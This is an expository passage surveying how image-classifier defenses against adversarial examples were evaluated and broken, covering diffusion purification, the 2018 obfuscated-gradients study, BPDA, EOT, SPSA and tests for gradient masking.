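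The most damaging mistake affected purifiers that use the original image as a guide. The guidance is often a gradient, so the attacker needs a second derivative, which standard software computes only on request. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the image only as a guide, so without the second derivative the attack had no meaningful gradient. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues repaired the gradient and measured 25.78%, even with the defender taking a majority vote over 128 purifications.

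For DiffPure, the published results on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255 are:

| Source | Gradient used | When an image counts as correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | One purification | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 48.05% |
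| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All of ten | 17.19% |

These tests used only 256 or 512 images and not always the same classifier, so differences of a few points mean little. The exact gradients did not beat the surrogate when one purification decided the result, although Kassis and colleagues reached their figure in only ten attack steps. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds losses at intermediate steps to disrupt the purification, had reported a similar 46.88%. Stricter scoring accounts for most of the drop below that level. The last row is the lowest because an image that fools the purifier only occasionally can still succeed at least once in ten attempts, but will rarely win a majority vote.

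Kassis and colleagues dispute the importance of the gradient dilemma. When they ran the DiffHammer attack with corrected gradients and majority voting, DiffPure classified 38.28% of images correctly, only three images fewer than under the standard attack. On GDMP, DiffHammer did worse than the standard attack, leaving accuracy at 25.39% rather than 16.80%. These results suggest that errors in the code explain much of DiffHammer's original advantage, although conflicting gradients are possible in principle.

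DiffPure still provides some protection against bounded changes, but it no longer outperforms adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two improved robustness, but Wang and colleagues found that purification usually made an adversarially trained network less robust. One such network had a robust accuracy of 60.0% alone and at most 51.75% on average with DiffPure in front of it.

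Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack that spreads smooth changes across neighboring pixels. It limits how different the image looks according to a learned measure of visual similarity, so individual pixels may change by more than 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table because the threat model is different. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on two other diffusion purifiers, and the accuracy of both fell to 0.0%. The purifier *TARO* proposes kept much higher accuracy, but the test covered only 64 images.

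### The cost of exact gradients

An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step purifies each image 4,000 times. If each purification takes 100 denoising steps, the attack runs the denoising network 400,000 times per image, not counting the gradient computation. Some researchers now choose purifiers that are practical to test. *NADD* (2026) uses diffusion models with 38 steps, few enough to compute exact gradients with 20 draws.

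*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages that AI agents use. Its attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step of the main purifiers, averages over the noise, and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. On a sample of 20 pages, a longer attack lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, so even an attack with exact gradients can overstate robustness if it stops too early.

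Other evaluations still rely on BPDA because the alternatives take more compute. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests its purifier with BPDA and EOT, and leaves one competing purifier out of the adaptive test because each run takes three diffusion passes. BPDA overestimated DiffPure's robust accuracy by more than 30 points, so this test may also greatly overestimate the audio purifier's robustness.

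## The 2018 test of nine published defenses

Athalye and colleagues counted 13 papers on defenses against adversarial examples at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They tested nine of the defenses and posted the results before the conference met. Their study introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" and later won a best paper award at ICML, another large machine-learning conference.

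They chose every paper that claimed robustness to a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. This rule excluded two papers with proofs, as well as the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues, which claimed only black-box security. It included one paper that proposed a way to detect adversarial examples but did not present it as a defense.

Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under the threat model in its paper, with the same dataset, distance measure and distortion bound. Breaking a defense with larger changes to the images is often easy and would not have refuted the paper's claims. The attacks ran until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, any wrong label counted as a success. On ImageNet, the attack had to produce a particular wrong label chosen at random, because accepting any wrong label would have counted minor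 errors, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

| Defense | Dataset | Distortion bound | Claimed robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | over 60% | 0% |
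| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | none quoted | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | none quoted | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 92–99% | 55% |
| Multi-step adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 46% | 47% |
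| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 16% | 15% |

(Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. The $\ell_2$ figures are averages per pixel. The claim for Defense-GAN comes from an attack with no fixed bound.)

Seven of the nine defenses, all but the two in the last rows, relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Each defense's inventors had tried some white-box attack, so they had considered informed attackers.

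### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) tried to make networks less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. Their defense replaces each pixel value with a row of digits that fills with ones as the value rises, like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds. A small change to a pixel usually leaves every digit the same, so the gradient is zero.

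Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient descent would fail against thermometer encoding, so they designed their own attack, which searched over the encoded digits. It reduced the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding to 50%. They then used seven steps of the same attack for adversarial training and reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.00% for the best earlier result against a white-box attack.

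Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which runs the real encoding forward and a smooth stand-in backward. For a pixel $x$ and the $k$-th of $l$ digits, the stand-in was a ramp:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\left(\max\left(x - k/l,\; 0\right),\; 1\right)$$

Rounding this ramp up to a whole number gives the real digit. (The paper says to round down, which would turn nearly every digit into 0.) The ramp has a slope of 1 above its threshold, so the attacker learns which way to move the pixel.

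Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 1% at a distortion bound of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network's. On the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% figure with the original attack, then reduced accuracy to 30% with their own.

Adversarial training without the encoding does better, at 47%. The encoded network probably did worse because it was trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack. Training it against the BPDA attack might have closed the gap, but Athalye and colleagues do not report testing this. Buckman and colleagues' own results already contained a warning sign. Images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network, without access to the encoded one, cut the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack.

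### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an ImageNet classifier. The defense enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros. An image of side $r$ fits into the frame in $(331-r+1)^2$ positions, so the number of possible patterns is

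$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(331-r+1)^2 = 12{,}528$$

Xie and colleagues reasoned that the strongest attack would have to fool the classifier on all 12,528 patterns at once. They called this "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge. Instead, they tested three weaker attackers. The first was oblivious and attacked the original classifier. The second knew about the random steps but attacked a single pattern, with the image in the center. The third attacked 21 fixed patterns together. The table gives the robust accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, under two of the attack algorithms. The tests used only images that the undefended network classified correctly.

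| Attacker | Carlini-Wagner attack | Fast gradient sign method, bound of 10/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| Attacks one pattern | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| Attacks 21 patterns | 62.9% | 32.8% |

Knowing about the defense barely helped the attacker who used one pattern. Using 21 patterns reduced accuracy by about a third, which suggests that more patterns would have reduced it further. The Carlini-Wagner attack cut accuracy to 0.6% on the same 21 patterns, but most of its images failed to fool the model when the defender drew new patterns, because the attack had overfitted to its sample.

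The 32.8% accuracy that the 2018 study takes as the defense's claim comes from the cruder single-step attack. The same attack left the undefended network with 33.0% accuracy, though on a larger set of images. The random steps therefore gave no visible protection against a single-step attacker who used 21 patterns.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which averages gradients over fresh random draws at every step, so the attacker never has to handle all 12,528 patterns together. An attack with 1,000 steps and ten draws per step, for example, samples 10,000 patterns but processes only ten at a time. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, and the classifier gave every image the label the attacker had chosen.

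They report this result only for Inception-v3. Xie and colleagues had recommended combining the random steps with a network trained by ensemble adversarial training, and this combination kept 86.1% accuracy under their 21-pattern Carlini-Wagner attack. A version of it came second among 107 defenses in a 2017 competition, scoring 0.924 compared with 0.773 for ensemble adversarial training alone. But the attackers in that competition had no access to the defenses, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the combination would perform against an informed attacker.

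### Other random defenses

Guo and colleagues had proposed five transformations of the input image. One of the two strongest removed random pixels and filled the gaps smoothly. The other, called quilting, rebuilt the image from patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues had tried white-box attacks without success, and thought it was crucial that the attacker did not know the random choices. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random cropping, BPDA against JPEG compression and coarser colors, and both against the two strongest transformations. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest distortion Guo and colleagues had considered.

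Stochastic activation pruning, by Guneet Dhillon and colleagues, keeps a random sample of units at each layer of the network, favoring those with large outputs, and sets the rest to zero. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with a single gradient step, computed on one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten draws at each one. They also had to fix a numerical fault that made the gradients explode, because the defense divides by numbers very close to zero. They reported an accuracy of 9% at a bound of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, but this result later needed correction.

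### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) designed *PixelDefend* to move each image back toward the kind of image the classifier had trained on. It uses PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. PixelDefend replaces each value in order with the most probable one within 16 brightness steps of the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so PixelDefend makes 3,072 choices per image, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

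The claimed accuracy of 46% was measured against an iterative attack on the classifier without the purifier. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, this attacker was oblivious, although Song and colleagues called the attack white-box because it used the classifier's weights.

Song and colleagues also considered an attacker who targets the purifier and the classifier together, and gave three reasons why he would struggle:

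- They had written out the whole purification as one very deep network and attacked that. The gradients vanished, and the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals.
- The probability that PixelCNN assigns to an image is hard to optimize by gradient descent.
- The purifier and the classifier had trained separately, so a change that fools one should seldom fool the other.

The first two reasons concern the search for adversarial examples, not their existence. The third bears on their existence, but Song and colleagues did not test it directly. They also pointed out that the failed attack had taken ten hours for 100 images. At six minutes per image, this would hardly deter a determined attacker. They did not claim to have settled the matter, and they promised to release their code and welcomed attacks.

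Athalye and colleagues ran the purifier forward but treated it as the identity in the backward pass, which avoided differentiating through the 3,072 choices. They used PixelCNN++, a newer version of the network, because a trained copy was available. The attack reduced accuracy from 95% on clean images to 9%. Song and colleagues had also reported 69% accuracy for PixelDefend combined with single-step adversarial training. When Athalye and colleagues combined PixelDefend with multi-step adversarial training, they found no improvement over the training alone.

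### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a similar idea with a different kind of network, a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image resembling the training data. To classify an image $x$, Defense-GAN searches for the $z$ that minimizes $\|G(z)-x\|^2$ and classifies $G(z)$ instead of $x$. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points.

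Samangouei and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defense, including the random starting points. On MNIST, 92% to 99% of the images still got the right label under a Carlini-Wagner attack, depending on the classifier. But that attack ran for only 100 steps and had to compute its gradient through the 200-step search. They argued that the difficulty of computing this gradient was a strength of the defense, and that a longer search made it more robust. As evidence, they reported that one classifier was 98.8% accurate under the fast gradient sign method with 200 search steps and 94.7% accurate with 25.

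This comparison is weak evidence because a short search also reproduces clean images badly. On another of their classifiers, accuracy without any attack was 92.7% with 25 steps and 98.6% with 200. Much of the gap under attack may therefore come from poor reconstruction.

Athalye and colleagues first used reparameterization to look for adversarial examples among the images Defense-GAN's generator can produce, and found one every time. The average distortion was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense, so even a perfect version of the defense would add little protection.

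The real Defense-GAN withstood this attack because its imprecise search altered the images. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 55% with distortions of up to 0.0051. This was the weakest attack result in the study, and 55% is an upper limit on the defense's robustness. Part of that accuracy depends on the search's imprecision, which a better attacker might learn to predict.

### A detector that failed against an oblivious attacker

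Xingjun Ma and colleagues had studied local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how the distances from a point to its neighbors are spread. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ neighbors, the estimate is

$$\text{LID} = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

With three neighbors at distances 1, 2 and 4, the LID is about 1.4. If the distances are 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 7.1. A high value means the neighbors are about equally far away. Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, and trained a detector on the LID at each layer of the network.

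Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also tried to evade the detector by adding a term to the Carlini-Wagner attack that rewarded a low local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), but the attack never succeeded. The gradient of the LID formula treats the image's current nearest neighbors as fixed. As the image moves, other images become its nearest neighbors, and the direction that looked best no longer helps. An attack with no limit on distortion, like this one, should always succeed eventually, so a success rate of zero pointed to a faulty search.

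Athalye and colleagues left the detector out of the attack altogether. They attacked the unprotected classifier and asked for a wrong label with high confidence. At a bound of 0.015, the classifier got 2% of these images right, and the detector accepted 97% of them as ordinary. It accepted 98% of images that nobody had altered. (The study's summary gives 5% at the larger bound of 0.031. Counting the images that the detector caught as correct would explain a figure of that size.)

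An oblivious attacker could succeed because the detector had learned from particular attacks. One version was trained on Carlini-Wagner images and another on fast gradient sign images, and both did well against several other standard attacks. The high-confidence images still evaded the detector. Athalye and colleagues therefore suggest that a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of adversarial examples in general. Carlini and Wagner had reached a similar conclusion about several detectors the year before.

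### Why multi-step adversarial training held

Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% accuracy for their adversarially trained network under 20-step PGD. The 2018 study measured 47% under much longer attacks, so these caused no more errors than the original attack.

The network has no rounding step, random choice or long loop to distort the gradient. It was also trained against a multi-step attack, which is much harder to mislead than a single-step one. Gradient attacks work properly on it and succeed on about half of the images. Athalye and colleagues say that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for obfuscated gradients that their own study recommends. They also note that adversarial training was difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection when the attacker measures distortion in another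 way.

Later networks have improved on the 47%. In a 2022 comparison by Nie and colleagues, the best adversarially trained network of one standard design, without extra training data, correctly classified 65.24% of the attacked images at the same bound, which still left more than a third misclassified. The comparison used AutoAttack, a stronger test than the 20-step PGD of 2017.

The robustness reported for cascade adversarial training, by Taesik Na and colleagues, also held up, but it was much lower. The method trains one network, generates images with an iterative attack on it, and adds them to the training set of a second network. The second network's training otherwise uses only single-step attacks, which take less computation. Na and colleagues had tested the defense with a strong optimization attack and reported 16% accuracy at a bound of 0.015. Multi-step adversarial training keeps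 over 70% at that bound.

### Replies and a correction

In a talk on the study, Athalye and Carlini (2018) said that they had reproduced the defenses' claimed results against the original attacks and had shown their own results to the researchers who proposed the defenses. They conceded that they might still have made mistakes, and pointed to their public code. The paper thanks researchers from five of the seven teams whose defenses it broke for discussing those defenses.

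The paper reports private messages in which two of the teams qualified their claims. Ma and colleagues stressed that they had not intended LID as a defense. Guo and colleagues said that quilting might be stronger against a partly informed attacker. In May 2018, three months after the attack appeared, Samangouei and colleagues posted a version of their paper that keeps the original claims and does not mention the attack.

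The most consequential reply came from Dhillon, the first author of stochastic activation pruning, who found that the attack on his defense had used a faulty copy of it. The original defense averages its output over many random runs, but *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reports that the copy left out the averaging. Carlini had written the copy and took sole responsibility for the error. Because a single run is noisier, he had to prune less to keep the accuracy on clean images at about 83%.

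The difference was large. The defense draws $r$ units at random from a layer of $m$, with replacement, and keeps every unit it draws at least once. A unit whose output is a share $p$ of the layer's total survives with probability

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^r$$

For a unit of average size, $p = 1/m$. The original paper recommends $r = m$, which gives a survival rate of about 63% in a large layer. The faulty copy used $r = 2m$, which gives about 86%, so it switched off average-sized units less than half as often as the real defense.

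The 2018 attack no longer worked against a correct version that averaged 100 runs, and accuracy stayed at the level Dhillon and colleagues had originally claimed. Even after 10,000 steps, fewer than half of the images got the label the attacker wanted. Images made on the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time. Since an attack that ignored the defense beat one that took it into account, the problem was probably in the gradients.

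Dhillon and Carlini then ran the network forward with pruning and computed the gradient without it, which is another use of BPDA. Accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion was correct, but for more than two years it had been based on an attack that did not work. They warn that BPDA often weakens attacks unless the attacker applies it carefully, because it follows an incorrect gradient.

They found the mistake only because both teams had released their code. When the 2018 study first appeared, complete code was available for only four of the nine defenses. Similar errors could affect the other reconstructions, although a serious error is less likely where the original claims were reproduced first, as with thermometer encoding.

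### Two more defenses from 2018

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the test on two white-box defenses for ImageNet classifiers published at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. They used a perturbation bound of 4/255, tighter than in either original paper, and reduced the accuracy of both defenses to 0%.

Pixel Deflection replaces some randomly chosen pixels with their neighbors and then smooths the image. Replacing pixels has no useful derivative, so Athalye and Carlini used BPDA for that step. They produced a chosen wrong label for 97% of images, counting an image only if it got that label in at least nine of ten runs.

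The other defense, the High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser, cleans the image with a trained network before classifying it. It makes no random choices and has ordinary gradients throughout, so it did not mask gradients. Athalye and Carlini ran standard PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together and got the label they chose every time.

The denoiser had been tested only with attacks on the classifier behind it. Its paper called these attacks white-box but acknowledged that Carlini and Wagner would call them oblivious. Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attackers is not useful. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker as extremely weak, to show that some defenses could not stop even that attacker, and many published defenses could already do so. Any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. Even in the black-box threat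 model, the attacker can know about the defense and lacks only its exact parameters.

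## Tests that reveal gradient masking, and their limits

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is weak, and evaluators can't tell which from the accuracy figure alone. To help them, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs alongside their attacks on the nine defenses, each a result that should not occur if the attacks are working.

### Five warning signs

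1. A single-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack could take the same single step and keep the result unless it found something better, so it should never do worse. If it does, the search has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them, just as one who knows about a defense can ignore that knowledge.
3. An attack with no distortion bound succeeds on fewer than 100% of images. Without a bound, the attacker could simply swap the image for one of a different class.
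4. Random search finds errors that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the bound.
5. A larger bound does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so success should not fall, and a much larger bound should raise it clearly.

The fourth sign depends on how rare the errors are. If they fill a share $p$ of the permitted region, $N$ random points hit at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With 100,000 points, this probability reaches 95% when $p$ is 0.00003. But errors common enough for random search to find should be easy for a gradient attack to find, because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel each other out, as in the toy classifier.

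A warning sign shows that an attack fell short of the best possible one, but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Such a bug can make an attack look weak even on a network whose gradients are not masked.

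### Reading a table of results

Suppose an evaluator reports these robust accuracies for a network that classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly. The figures are invented.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | No bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 70% | 58% | 49% | not run |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74% | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Transfer from another network | 84% | 79% | 71% | not run |
| 100,000 random points | 88% | 88% | 87% | not run |

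Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The single-step attack beats PGD at every bound, which is the first sign of gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD stays at 66% when the bound doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, which is the fifth. The other three signs are absent, at least on average.

The evaluator can't claim 66% robust accuracy at 8/255, because the single-step attack already lowers accuracy to 58%. Even 58% may be too high, since the two attacks may fool the network on different images. Out of 100 images, the network gets 42 wrong under the single-step attack and 34 under PGD. If 20 are in both groups, at least one attack succeeds on 42 + 34 − 20 = 56 images, and robust accuracy is at most 44%.

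### Checks that use no gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave a practical test for the second sign. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack finds. Nobody can compute the worst-case loss for a large network, but if a stronger attack finds a higher loss, the obscurity is at least the difference between the two attacks' losses.

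Their stronger attack was SPSA, an optimization method from 1992 that estimates the gradient by trying out changes. It changes every pixel at once, up or down at random, and measures the effect on the output $f$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+\delta v_i)-f(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i$$

Each entry of $v_i$ is +1 or −1, and $\delta$ is the size of the trial change. For a linear function with gradient $g$, the fraction equals $g \cdot v_i$. Multiplying by $v_i$ gives each entry of $g$ plus contributions from the other pixels, which average to zero over many trials.

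The method can also work when a defense rounds its input. Take the earlier example with pixels of 0.62 and 0.31, which the defense rounds to one decimal place before computing $2a - 3b$. With $\delta = 0.1$, raising both pixels gives a score of 0.2 and lowering both gives 0.4, so the estimate is (−1, −1). Raising the first and lowering the second gives 0.8, while the reverse gives −0.2, so the estimate is (5, −5). The average of the two estimates is (2, −3), the same gradient that BPDA finds by ignoring the rounding. With $\delta = 0.01$, no rounded value would change and the estimate would be zero.

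SPSA reduced the accuracy of a version of PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%. On ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by JPEG compression from 15% to 0%. Uesato and colleagues also broke random resizing and the High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser, but with gradient attacks.

They then ran SPSA on an adversarially trained network, which they did not suspect of masking. Its accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. They called this "far from conclusive", but it is the result an evaluator would hope for.

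The per-image figure matters because an average can hide images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and the gradient attack fails. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that such images are rare. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) made this check on another adversarially trained network. Accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, and the two attacks reached similar losses on most images.

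Gradient-free attacks can fail too, and Carlini and colleagues warn that they often do on randomized models. SPSA estimates the gradient by dividing the difference between two outputs by $2\delta$, but a randomized defense makes new random choices for each output. If these choices change the difference by 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the estimate is off by 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. If SPSA does worse than PGD on such a model, both attacks may therefore be weak.

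### Checks with a substitute model

A transfer attack, which uses images made on a substitute model, also avoids the target's gradients, and it had already beaten the direct attack on a distilled network. But it can fail against a target that isn't robust if the substitute is too different from that target. Uesato and colleagues found that a classifier with the denoiser kept 75% accuracy against adversarial images made on the classifier alone, but 0% against a direct attack.

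Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, fitted the substitute more closely. They added several levels of random noise to the images they wanted to attack, recorded the defended model's raw scores, and trained a substitute to reproduce them by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(Z^{\text{target}}_j(x_i+r_i)-Z^{\text{sub}}_j(x_i+r_i)\right)^2$$

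where $r_i$ is the noise and $K$ is the number of labels. The noisy copies teach the substitute how the target's scores change around each image. Hashemi and colleagues used raw scores because rounding can hide the effect of slight noise on the probabilities. They report fooling models protected by thermometer encoding, Defense-GAN and two other defenses, in cases where two standard black-box attacks failed. Their attacker needs the raw scores, which many services don't reveal, but an evaluator has them.

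A failed transfer attack is weak evidence against gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) relies partly on such a failure to argue that an object detector's gradients are sound, since transferred images had almost no effect while white-box attacks had a strong one. Its better evidence is that results changed steadily as the white-box attack went from 10 steps to 100. The paper leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

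### A defense that passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their signs might not cover every case of masking. Researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound. This inference fails because a defense that weakens every attack by a similar amount leaves the attacks' ranking unchanged. Attacks still succeed more often with more steps or larger perturbation bounds, but every result overstates the defense's robustness.

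*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives Parametric Noise Injection as an example. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during adversarial training how much noise to use. Its inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues compared it with the same networks adversarially trained without noise, using ten-step PGD with and without EOT. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet for the variant that learns one noise level per layer.

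| Network and bound | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to help. With EOT, the noisy network did worse than the noiseless one in all sixteen combinations of network, bound and noise type. (The ResNet-50 tests used 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.) The networks kept some robustness because of their adversarial training, so masking explains only the gain from the noise.

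Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper's report that the defense passed all five checks and did not rerun them on their own networks. If the original checks were sound, the result still shows that passing the checklist does not prove the absence of gradient masking. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that the expanded list may still miss some cases.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses three such checks to test whether its defense obfuscates gradients. Attacks should succeed more often with more steps and with greater strength, and white-box attacks should beat black-box ones. The earlier noise defense had reportedly passed all three checks.

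### Measuring masking by degree

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, objected that the checklist gives only yes-or-no answers and tried to measure how far a network masks its gradients. One of the two best measures was the cosine similarity between the changes made by a single-step attack and by PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had used a similar comparison on adversarially trained networks. The other was the similarity between PGD's total change to the image after one step and after the next, averaged over the attack:

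$$\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\cos\left(p^{(i)},\,p^{(i+1)}\right)$$

Here $p^{(i)}$ is the change after step $i$ of $I$. A low value means the attack keeps having to correct its course.

The table shows the first measure and the robust accuracies for several CIFAR-10 networks at a bound of 8/255.

| Network | Similarity | Single step | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
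| Single-step adversarial training, bound of 16/255 | 0.07 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training, bound of 8/255 | 0.72 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% |

The last two are published defenses, and their similarity scores are clearly lower than those of the other published defenses Gomes tested, which range from 0.65 to 0.77. Such a measure could be useful because an evaluator could easily have missed the problem with Feature Scatter. Single-step attacks did worse than PGD on it, unbounded PGD always succeeded, and SPSA beat PGD by only half a point, but AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 39%.

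But the ordinary network scores as low as the worst masked one, although PGD fools it every time. A low similarity therefore shows that the loss surface bends sharply, but an attack may still succeed. The measure correlates with the gap between single-step and stronger attacks partly by construction, because a step in the wrong direction does less damage. Gomes notes that scores vary between architectures, so an evaluator needs a robust network of the same design for comparison.

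Pintor and colleagues automated a different set of checks. Their program raises an alarm if:

- the gradient is zero or unavailable
- tiny random changes make the loss jump
- the attack discards a successful image
- the loss is still improving when the attack stops
- an image fools the substitute but not the target
- an unbounded attack fails

Most of these warning signs suggest a fix, such as BPDA for a missing gradient or more steps for an unfinished search. Pintor and colleagues state that a stronger attack may still succeed even if none of these signs appear.

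### Planting an error for the attack to find

A more direct test is to check whether the attack can find an error that is known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for one image at a time:

1. Pick random points well inside the permitted region around the image, and one or more on its edge.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one that has two labels.
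3. Train the new layer to give the inner points one label and the edge points the other.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the bound, so an attack that finds none is too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with a similar number of tries. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

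They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defenses, all of which stronger attacks can break, and 11 evaluations failed. In one of these, the attack found a planted error for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let some layers keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100% and reduced the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

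A good attack must pass this test, but two flawed evaluations also passed it. In one, the attack steered images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot expose this error because the modified network classifies every unaltered image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

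### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The planted-error test later raised doubts about a defense that had unusually persuasive evidence of robustness. "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposes a defense that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. An unbounded attack on this defense turned a blank image into something that looked like the target class, which suggested that the gradients were informative. The defense also did well against AutoAttack.

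*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found that the original attack passed the planted-error test only 60% of the time. The loss around an image had sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when the random choices were held fixed. CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers' predictions, was another problem. It subtracts the highest scores, sorts what remains and keeps one value per label. The researchers replaced it with a plain average, attacked that version, and used the resulting images against the real defense.

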